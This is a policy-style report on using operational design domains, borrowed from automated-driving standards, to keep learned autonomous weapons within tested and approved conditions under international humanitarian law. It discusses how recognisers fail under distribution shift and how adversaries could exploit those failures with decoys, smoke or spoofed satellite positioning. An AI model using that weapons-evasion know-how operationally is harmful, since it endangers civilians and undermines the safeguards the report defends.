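# Operational design domains as a legal safeguard for autonomous weapons

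## Why a learned weapon's reliability depends on its conditions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might state that its system drives only on motorways, in daylight and below a certain speed. Makers could provide a similar statement for an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Such a statement matters most for learned weapons, which are autonomous weapons whose target recognition comes from machine learning on example data. Their behaviour in one setting can be a poor predictor of their behaviour in another, and under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, people are expected to foresee what a weapon will do before they use it.

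A US Air Force experiment made public in 2021 shows how a change in conditions can make a target-recognition program unreliable. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but it reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

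This is a general's spoken account and should be weighed as such. Defense One does not give the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so the story does not show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the angle. The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers, not a score from an earlier test under easier conditions. Military Times later reported that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The program is now about five years old, and its score does not indicate how well a current recogniser would perform. The experiment is still useful because it showed a steep fall in accuracy with no matching fall in confidence.

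### What a recogniser learns, and what a test measures

A recogniser is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in sensor data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs a score for each class of object it covers, such as missile launcher, truck or tank. Training begins with images that people have labelled. A computer runs an image through the function, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the correct classes get the high scores. No one writes a definition of a missile launcher, so the function comes to depend on whatever patterns in the examples help separate the classes. Some of these patterns may come from the vantage point rather than the object, such as a long shadow or the side-on outline of a raised tube, which is not visible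 from overhead.

The training distribution is the population of situations from which the training examples come. It covers which objects appear, through which sensors, from what angles, in what weather and in what proportions. Engineers normally hold back some examples and measure accuracy on those, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-back examples usually come from the same population as the rest. Distribution shift is a difference between that population and the one the system meets in use. An out-of-distribution input is a single piece of sensor data unlike the data used to train and test the model.

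Let a(c) be the recogniser's accuracy in condition c, such as an oblique view, an overhead view or fog, and let p(c) be the share of test images from that condition. The test score is the sum of p(c) × a(c) over all the conditions. In use, the weapon meets those conditions in different shares, q(c), so its accuracy is the sum of q(c) × a(c). The two sums are guaranteed to be equal only if the shares match or the recogniser is equally accurate in every condition. Where p(c) is zero, the test has not measured a(c), so a recogniser that was tested only on oblique views and scored superbly could be excellent or useless from overhead.

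Testing on more images from the same population does not show how reliable a weapon will be in a different one. If a recogniser gets 900 out of 1,000 randomly drawn images right, its accuracy on the population they were drawn from is 90%, give or take about two percentage points. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to roughly 0.6 of a point. Neither margin covers the error from using the weapon on a different population, and a large test can make the accuracy figure look more general than it is.

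A learned weapon can become less reliable in a new setting even if the objects there look the same as they did in testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recogniser flags 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of civilian trucks. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 98% of its flags are on launchers. Over a road that carries 200 trucks for every launcher, the same recogniser with the same error rates produces an average of 0.95 correct flags and four false ones per launcher, so about 80% of its flags are on trucks. A weapon's reliability therefore depends partly on the number of civilians present, apart from that number's importance in law.

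The program's misplaced confidence probably has a similar explanation, though Defense One does not report how the program calculated that confidence. Many recognisers turn their scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes they cover. An image of something wholly unfamiliar still gets percentages, and one may be high. Engineers can adjust the percentages so that answers with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but they make that adjustment using examples too, and it can be relied on only for the population those examples came from.

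Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted by Defense One, calls systems of this kind brittle because they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Developers of driverless cars address this problem by collecting more varied data, but armed forces often cannot. They may have many satellite and drone images but few from other views, and pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic data, images generated artificially from real ones. This can widen the range of training conditions, but only by the variations its makers thought to include, and someone still has to check that the artificial images resemble what the sensor will see.

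### What the law requires people to foresee

IHL's main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. They depend on a forecast of what the weapon will do, and for a learned weapon that forecast rests on test results, though IHL sets no standard for training data. The rules are set out in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists a counterpart to each in customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

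The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, for as long as they do so. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Someone who fires at a vehicle in view makes that judgement about that vehicle, whereas activating an autonomous weapon requires making it in advance about whatever will later match the weapon's target profile, the sensed features that cause the weapon to treat something as a target. If the weapon's recogniser confuses trucks with launchers in low light, the weapon will strike trucks in those conditions, and the user can prevent this only if they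 know about the error beforehand.

A ban on indiscriminate attacks follows from the same principle, and it covers attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigns for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, reads the ban strictly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) classes activating an autonomous weapon as an indiscriminate attack if the user does not know what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. It compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to blind firing. On that reading, the Air Force program would have been unfit for use from overhead even if, by luck, it had hit only missiles.

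Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are predictions. The planner can start from a known target with an ordinary weapon, but with an autonomous one the target, place and time may all be unknown in advance. The planner therefore has to know who is likely to be near any possible strike and how often the weapon will strike the wrong thing. On the road in the example above, a planner who relied on the test figure would expect about two wrong strikes in a hundred and would get about eighty. Lawyers may prefer to assess mistaken strikes under the rule of distinction, but the planner needs an accurate error rate under either rule.

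The duty to take precautions is the most practical of these rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. To choose the less harmful of two weapons, a commander has to compare how they will perform in the conditions of the attack, because the weapon that identifies targets more reliably in clear weather may do so less reliably in fog. Legal experts at the workshop behind the study by Bruun and colleagues thought that a user should know, among other things, which environmental factors could affect the weapon's functioning and what risk of misidentification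 it carries. Several did not think that the user needs deep technical knowledge of its programming. If both views are right, someone other than the user must turn the test evidence into conditions that a commander can recognise in the field.

States disagree about how much foresight is enough. The ICRC holds that commanders, when they activate a weapon, must assess every strike it could make over the whole area and period of its activity, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The United States is more permissive. It accepts some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will apply force, provided that the weapon keeps to its target profile and to a geographical area fixed in advance. For a learned weapon, however, the American position depends just as heavily on test conditions as the ICRC's, because a target profile does not restrain the weapon if the recogniser misapplies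 it in the area concerned.

Neither position requires certainty. States and experts have suggested phrases such as "reasonably certain" and "sufficient assurance". As Bruun and colleagues point out, IHL sets no maximum failure rate, so neither 90% nor 99% accuracy is a legal pass mark. Whatever level a lawyer finds acceptable, the accuracy figure has to hold in the circumstances of the attack. In the legal debate, this is called technical predictability, meaning whether a system performs a task as well as it did in testing, in earlier uses or on its training data.

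### Article 36 and the states it binds

Additional Protocol I also requires a check much earlier, usually in peacetime. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that applies to that state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because of the word "some", a reviewer must consider the settings in which the weapon would be used as well as the weapon itself, and may approve it with conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the relevant settings are those of normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. Article 36 prescribes no procedure for the review, but the ICRC has published a guide to help fill that gap.

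A legal review is thus also a forecast, and reviewers make it further from the battlefield than any commander does. Buchan warns that systems with incomplete or biased training data may act unpredictably in environments they have not met before. He adds that a good test record without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". That seems a little strong, since armed forces rely on plenty of equipment whose record they understand better than its workings. But the concern does apply once conditions change, because without an explanation reviewers have no grounds for assuming that the record will hold in an untested setting.

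Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol, which do not include the United States or Israel. Both states carry out reviews, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that the article reflects customary law, while Israel praises the practice but does not call it a customary duty. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) takes the opposite view, that the article merely codifies a customary duty to implement the law in good faith. Buchan takes a position in between, arguing that the general duty to "respect and ensure respect" for IHL, which binds all states, requires a review before a new weapon is fielded. Article 36 goes further, since it applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

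Fewer states are known to conduct legal reviews than the number of parties would suggest. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20. The true number may be higher, since states tend to keep their reviews secret, but outsiders can seldom check whether a review took place, let alone which conditions the reviewers considered. This weakens any safeguard that relies on legal review.

Neither the rules on attack nor the duty of review can be applied to a learned weapon without considering the conditions of its use. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that one can rarely tell from a military AI system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits of use usually matter far more. If a learned weapon is reliable only under certain conditions, those who approve it should state those conditions and clear the weapon for them alone. Those who use it should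 activate it only where, and only for as long as, they can expect the conditions to hold.

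## How operational design domains work in automated driving

The car industry takes its standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, a document that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text of the current edition as ISO and SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". A note to the definition, which the British standards body BSI reproduces in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), gives examples: limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The list is not exhaustive, so a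 manufacturer can add any other condition on which the system depends.

An ODD is defined by the conditions engineers designed the car to handle, which may differ from those in which tests have shown it works. A car can fail inside its ODD and cope well outside it. Guidance from the University of York therefore calls for a demonstration that the vehicle drives safely in the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A maker that cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough in those conditions may have to narrow them.

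### Who notices that the conditions have changed

J3016 calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, but not choosing a destination. The levels of automation depend on how the driver and the system divide this work. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while a human stays ready to take over. At Level 4 the system doesn't need a human ready to take over, and at Level 5 it also has no ODD limits.

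An ODD matters most at Levels 3 and 4, because nobody has to watch the road while the vehicle is inside it. The driver assistance rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, likewise allow only an automated driving system (Level 3 or above) to let the driver disengage, because only such a system can handle every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further human input. Makers of Level 2 systems also state operating conditions, but they rely on the driver to notice when those conditions end.

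A car can leave its ODD without any fault, for example when the motorway ends or fog comes down. J3016 calls the response to such an exit, or to a serious fault, the fallback. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and goes on driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, return to its depot, or stop in its lane.

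J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system that has one may lack the other. A car may also have to drive briefly outside its ODD to stop safely. The fallback therefore has to work in some conditions that the normal driving function was not designed for, and good results inside the ODD do not show that it will.

The system or a dispatcher also has to detect when the vehicle is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (the conditions in the place of deployment) and the current operational domain (the conditions around the vehicle at that moment). Comparing current conditions with the ODD should reveal an approaching boundary early enough to hand over control, stop, or continue in a reduced mode. The standard requires manufacturers to define the ODD so that this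 comparison is possible, but does not set requirements for the monitoring itself.

### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503 divides a domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the vehicle itself. BSI had used the same division in its 2020 specification, PAS 1883. Each category has a hierarchy of attributes, so a manufacturer can narrow weather to rainfall, and rainfall to a rate in millimetres per hour.

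Domains built this way can differ greatly. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* contrasts a low-speed shuttle that runs on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system limited to dry, four-lane divided roads. The table gives an invented domain for a Level 4 shuttle between a railway station and a hospital.

| Heading | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | One mapped 4 km route on local roads; junctions with traffic lights | Roundabouts; roadworks |
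| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain below 2.5 mm an hour; a working data connection | Snow; visibility under 200 m |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 40 km/h when dry and 25 km/h in rain | Trams |

The shuttle sets off on a dry morning at 40 km/h. Rain begins at 1 mm an hour, which is still inside the domain, but the speed limit drops to 25 km/h because the domain links speed to rainfall. When the rain reaches 3 mm an hour, the shuttle is outside its domain, so it pulls in at the next stop and waits. If short bursts of rain kept halting it, the maker could add a time element to the boundary. ISO gives the example of allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. ISO also asks for an objective measurement of every attribute, so "daylight" would probably have to be defined as a minimum light level.

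A police officer might step into a junction and wave the shuttle through a red light. The table could be read as covering the officer as a pedestrian or as not covering the officer at all. This vagueness is risky because, under ISO's drafting rule, a maker who names a broad attribute also includes all the standard's subattributes beneath it, whether or not the text mentions them. A short, loose domain therefore commits the maker to more conditions than a long, precise one. Writing "rain" includes every intensity of rain, and naming a zone includes everything inside it that the text doesn't exclude.

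ISO also accepts that, in practice, no definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment, so it calls for the vehicle to have fallback manoeuvres. It also calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. One of the tests outside the domain checks whether the system rejects an attempt to switch it on.

### How regulators give a domain legal force

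UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, goes furthest in writing the domain into law. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers a Level 3 function. The system may activate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate traffic in opposite directions. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. Before a foreseeable boundary, such as the end of the motorway, the system must signal the driver to take over, and must do so early enough for the car to stop short of the boundary if the driver does nothing. For unplanned events, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop on its own. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, farther than a driver can see in thick fog.

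Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the maker intends a vehicle to drive itself, and the authorities assess whether it can do so safely and legally. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is broadly immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company answers to the regulator instead. A handover at the edge of the domain therefore transfers legal responsibility as well as control of the car. Much of the Act depends on secondary legislation, and the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The EU's approach is narrower. Since 2022, according to a text on EUR-Lex, it has let makers sell driverless vehicles for specific use cases, up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

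On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for identical rules on automated driving under two separate treaties. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online archive of vehicle regulation, record that the forum established a global technical regulation that day under a 1998 agreement. China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those in favour. The vote did not make the text domestic law. Each party then begins its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and may report that it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

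Under the other treaty, a 1958 agreement whose parties accept one another's vehicle approvals, the text is still a draft, numbered Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) issued a depositary notice on 30 July that gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them do. This timetable fits the January 2027 date that the forum official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected, but not the prediction in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the regulation would enter into force in roughly a month.

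The new rules require each maker to describe its own ODD rather than setting one for all vehicles. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft from early 2026, the description has to cover geography, roads, weather, light and other road users. The maker must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service, and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese co-chair explains that the drafts rely on these measures more than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. This approach suits a technology whose domains vary so much, but the safeguard then depends heavily on how well regulators can audit a maker's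 own account of the system's limits.

### Autopilot outside its stated conditions

Tesla stated conditions for using Autopilot, but the car did not enforce them. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which steered and controlled speed under the driver's supervision. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering function, only on highways and limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic. But drivers could switch it on elsewhere if the car detected suitable lane markings.

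On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, during which the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design had let him rely on it too much and in ways that conflicted with Tesla's guidance. In its 2017 report the board recommended that Tesla and five other makers install safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the makers had done so.

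A Model 3 crashed in much the same way at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, again on a road that other vehicles could cross. The crash again killed the driver, who had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before. In its 2020 report, the NTSB found that contributing causes included Tesla's failure to limit the system to its design conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method. It repeated both recommendations. Tesla maintained that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

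J3016 partly supports Tesla's argument, since it assigns the supervising role to the driver at Level 2. But it assigns roles by a system's design, not by how people behave. In its own example, a driver who neglects to watch the road while using cruise control is still the driver, so the standard establishes who should be watching without ensuring that they do. The two crashes are not evidence of how often drivers ignored the manual, and nobody can know whether these two drivers would have seen the lorries if they had been steering. But a lock based on road type would have kept Autosteer off in both places.

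In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that added warnings and stricter checks on drivers, including when they used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Tesla's manual advises drivers to use Autosteer only on those highways, but the updated software still let them use it elsewhere. Regulation 157, by contrast, requires that a lane-keeping system be unable to activate on the wrong kind of road. This difference matters even more for an autonomous weapon, because nobody supervises each engagement after activation the way a driver supervises a car. A limit that exists only in the weapon's manual can influence the decision to activate it, but cannot stop it from firing once conditions change.

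### The San Francisco power cut

Enforcement inside the vehicle brings a different problem, because many cars stopping at once can block a city's streets. Each stationary car may still meet the definition of a minimal risk condition if its hazard lights are flashing. The problem appeared on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cut affected 130,000 customers at one point (Fortune, 2025), and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

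Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) suggests that the cars were designed to handle dark traffic lights. The software treats them as four-way stops, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds, and the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses, which added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. This is the operator's own account, and it does not include how many cars stopped or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings do not give a success rate.

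Such a queue can grow very fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 cars each ask for help once an hour and that each answer takes a minute. Ten people can just keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask ten times an hour, the service needs a hundred people. Each car's domain could list a working data connection, which ISO classes as an environmental condition, and every car could meet that condition while the whole fleet waited for an answer. The missing condition is enough staff to help all the cars at once, which a maker who tests one car at a time is unlikely to discover.

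Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That may be difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively", and by refining confirmation protocols that it had adopted as a precaution in its early deployment. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queues, but people will also check the cars' decisions less often. The UN rules do not yet settle how much a fleet may depend on remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the subjects that their first versions leave out.

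## What an operating domain for a weapon is, and where rules already ask for one

Engineers test a weapon that uses machine learning, a legal reviewer and a fielding authority approve it, and a commander sends it on a mission, where it faces whatever weather, traffic and enemy are there. The conditions can differ at each stage, so a single statement of the weapon's operational design domain (ODD) does not describe the whole safeguard.

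### Four sets of conditions

A condition here means a description of everything about a situation that affects the weapon, including the place, time of day, weather, type of target, number of civilians nearby and any enemy attempt to deceive the weapon's sensors. The table illustrates the four sets of conditions that matter, using an invented example of a weapon that targets missile launchers.

| Set | Who determines it | Invented example |
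|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions (T) | Engineers, who judge how far the test results extend | Farmland and desert; daylight; visibility above 2 km; up to five civilian trucks per launcher; two known types of decoy |
| Approved domain (C) | The legal reviewer and the fielding authority | The same, but farmland only and visibility above 3 km |
| Mission limits (M) | The commander, for one use | A square of farmland 10 km across; 08:00 to 10:00; launchers only; at most two strikes; all the other approved limits |
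| Actual conditions (A) | Weather, civilians and the enemy | Whatever the weapon meets in that square during those two hours |

The safeguard holds when A ⊆ M ⊆ C ⊆ T, where ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. A then lies inside T, so the weapon meets only conditions that its test results cover. This arrangement is original to this report. None of the rules discussed below uses it, though most contain part of it.

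A domain exit occurs when actual conditions move outside the mission limits, for example because fog comes down at nine o'clock, or because a relief convoy turns onto the road and there are now thirty trucks for each launcher. This does not necessarily mean anyone did something wrong, since the commander's forecast may have been sensible. A sensor or a person has to detect the exit while the weapon is in the air, because it cannot be found by checking documents.

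Suppose the commander sends the weapon over desert. The testers had good results there, but the authority approved only farmland, so M is no longer inside C. The weapon may well perform as it did in the tests, but the commander has still used it where nobody with the authority to approve it had done so, whether or not the approval legally binds commanders. Anyone who compares the order with the approval can see this before launch.

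An approval can also cover conditions that were never tested. If the authority cleared the weapon for woodland based on results from farmland, C would no longer lie inside T. A commander who kept to every limit would then be relying on an error rate that nobody had measured, and could not tell this from the approval. This is probably the most dangerous of these failures, because the people in the field have done everything right and have the least chance of finding out.

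The limit of five trucks per launcher assumes the same recogniser as in the earlier example of the road crowded with trucks. At that ratio, it produces 0.1 false flags for every 0.95 correct ones, so about a tenth of its flags are on trucks, a far smaller share than on the crowded road. Whether a tenth is tolerable is a legal judgement, but the ratio has to be one of the domain's conditions, because a domain that listed only "launchers and civilian trucks" would cover the crowded road as well.

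Mission limits also need care, because a commander's order normally fixes the place, time, targets and number of strikes but may not mention fog. Read literally, an order that doesn't mention fog allows the weapon to be used in it, and M then extends beyond C. The order therefore has to carry over any approved limits it does not tighten. Commanders can choose the place and time but can only forecast visibility and traffic, so they also need to know what the weapon will do if those forecasts are wrong.

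T has no exact boundary. Engineers who tested at visibilities of 2, 4 and 6 km could reasonably extend the results to 3 km, but not to 500 metres. They also have to consider combinations of conditions, since a weapon tested in haze by day and in clear air at night remains untested in haze at night. The weapon will still make mistakes inside T. If the inclusions hold, the error rate measured in testing is a fair guide to the error rate on the mission, but that rate may be too high for the weapon to be lawful.

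The maker's ODD is not in the chain because it is a claim about design that the tests may not confirm. The approved domain should be the part of that ODD that the evidence supports and the authority accepts.

### Limits that resemble a domain

A geofence is a boundary on a map that software prevents a vehicle or weapon from crossing. It limits only location, which is one of several conditions in a domain. A weapon can therefore be inside its geofence but outside its approved domain because of fog, a convoy or a new kind of decoy. Geofences are attractive because satellite positioning makes them easy to check, but an enemy can undermine that check by jamming or falsifying the satellite signal.

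Rules of engagement are orders from a government or senior command about when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They reflect policy as well as law, and they can forbid a strike that the weapon would carry out perfectly, for example near a neutral country's border. If engineers replaced the weapon's target recogniser with a much better one, the approved operating domain could grow while the rules of engagement stayed the same.

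The target profile determines only what the weapon will treat as a target, such as a "tracked vehicle with a raised launch tube". It is easier to mistake for a domain because people often describe an autonomous weapon by what it attacks. The weapon might apply the profile well on farmland but confuse launchers with cranes in a port. A narrower profile doesn't solve this, because the recogniser still has to match it to what the sensor detects.

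Engineers also give every missile and aircraft a performance envelope, meaning the speeds, altitudes, temperatures and other physical conditions in which the hardware works. This envelope can be much wider than the domain in which a learned recogniser is reliable. A drone that can fly above thick haze may be unable to tell a launcher from a lorry through it. Armed forces have long experience of physical envelopes, and may mistake a weapon's ability to reach a place for evidence that it can identify targets there.

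### Where the comparison with cars fails

An enemy can discover or guess which conditions a weapon handles badly and then create them, by using smoke or decoys, or by parking launchers among civilian lorries. Someone who wants the weapon to fail therefore controls some of the conditions in its operating domain. Rain can also defeat a car's sensors, but nobody creates it for that purpose. Car makers do have to consider vandals and pranksters, but they face deliberate interference on a much smaller scale.

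Armed forces also have a good reason to keep domains secret, since a published list of limits would show an enemy how to evade the weapon. Road regulators can require a manufacturer to describe its ODD and can audit the description, but few people outside a defence ministry could do the same for a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, requires any model developed with classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data. Commanders and operators still have to know the limits, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

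Makers of both cars and weapons will face pressure to widen a domain. A car maker wants more customers, but an outside regulator can refuse. Where a defence ministry approves its own weapons, the people who set the limits work for the same organisation as the people who want them relaxed. A losing force also has far stronger reasons than a car company to stretch an approval. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and makes a senior official in each part of defence responsible for ensuring that staff identify and manage the risks of those trade-offs.

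A car that leaves its ODD can usually pull over, and stopping is nearly always acceptable, even though the San Francisco power cut showed that it can cause problems. A missile in flight can't pull over, and an air-defence system that stops firing when conditions change may leave the people beneath it unprotected. JSP 936 reflects this difficulty by calling for careful consideration of whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", that is, keep working in some form after a failure.

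### The British directive

JSP 936 uses the car industry's term, "operational design domain" (ODD). It applies to almost all the AI that the ministry develops or buys to meet a defence need, from personnel software to weapons, so its ODD clauses are general. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, and the ODD clauses contain both.

The UK Ministry of Defence holds that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD, or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside it. Staff must define the operating context clearly and explain it to operators and to those who own the risk. They must also limit the system's behaviour, and the limits may be "geospatial, temporal, or functional". If they buy a civilian robot for military use, they must identify what the ministry's directive calls the "military delta" in its ODD, and test whether the robot performs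 worse in military conditions than in the possibly benign ones it was designed for.

The testing clauses require testers to demonstrate the AI across its ODD, including at the boundary and in realistic edge cases, and to show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside it. Where possible, testers should collect the data for independent verification separately from the training data, and the verification data should include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary. They should also provide evidence that they tested enough, such as a measure of how much of the ODD the tests covered. The clauses only recommend this evidence, but a reviewer would need it to judge whether an approval covers conditions that were not tested.

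JSP 936 also defines the "approved ODD" as "the environment in which the AI has been demonstrated as achieving acceptable performance", which staff must specify clearly. This ties C to T by definition, so clearing a weapon for woodland based on farmland tests would contradict the directive. Someone must also monitor the operating environment "at a contextually appropriate rate" to ensure that the system stays within its ODD. This partly checks the actual conditions, but the directive does not set a suitable rate for a weapon that crosses several kinds of terrain in ten minutes.

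The directive is weakest in what it requires of commanders. It does not expressly ban using a system outside its approved ODD, or specify what must happen when monitoring shows that the system has left it. The closest clause requires staff to withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. But a weapon can leave its domain without visibly misbehaving. An operator who watched only the output of the US Air Force's overconfident recogniser would have had no reason to withdraw it.

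The cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it after assessing the added risk. But the directive forbids adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk, and it calls for special attention to AI that produces "kinetic effects", such as strikes. A use with a critical ethical risk goes to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

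### The American directive

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, deals only with weapons and sets many of the same limits in different words. It requires testing, training and doctrine to ensure that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable" countermeasures. No test can include every countermeasure, and under this wording the testers decide which ones are realistic and practicable.

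The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a period and geographical area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In terms of the four sets, A must stay inside M, with a fallback in case it does not. The "other" constraints can include fog or traffic, but only if the commander's intentions or the weapon's designers have made those constraints explicit.

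Senior officials approve the domain through a separate process. They must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon may need another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials approved. That list is close to an ODD for a weapon. A retrained recogniser or a new kind of decoy could be enough to require another review.

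The senior review does not apply, however, to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, although the general requirements on testing and engagement limits still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need, which is when a commander is most likely to want to use the weapon somewhere new.

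### The ICRC's proposed limits

Out of concern for harm to civilians, the ICRC has recommended operating limits since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

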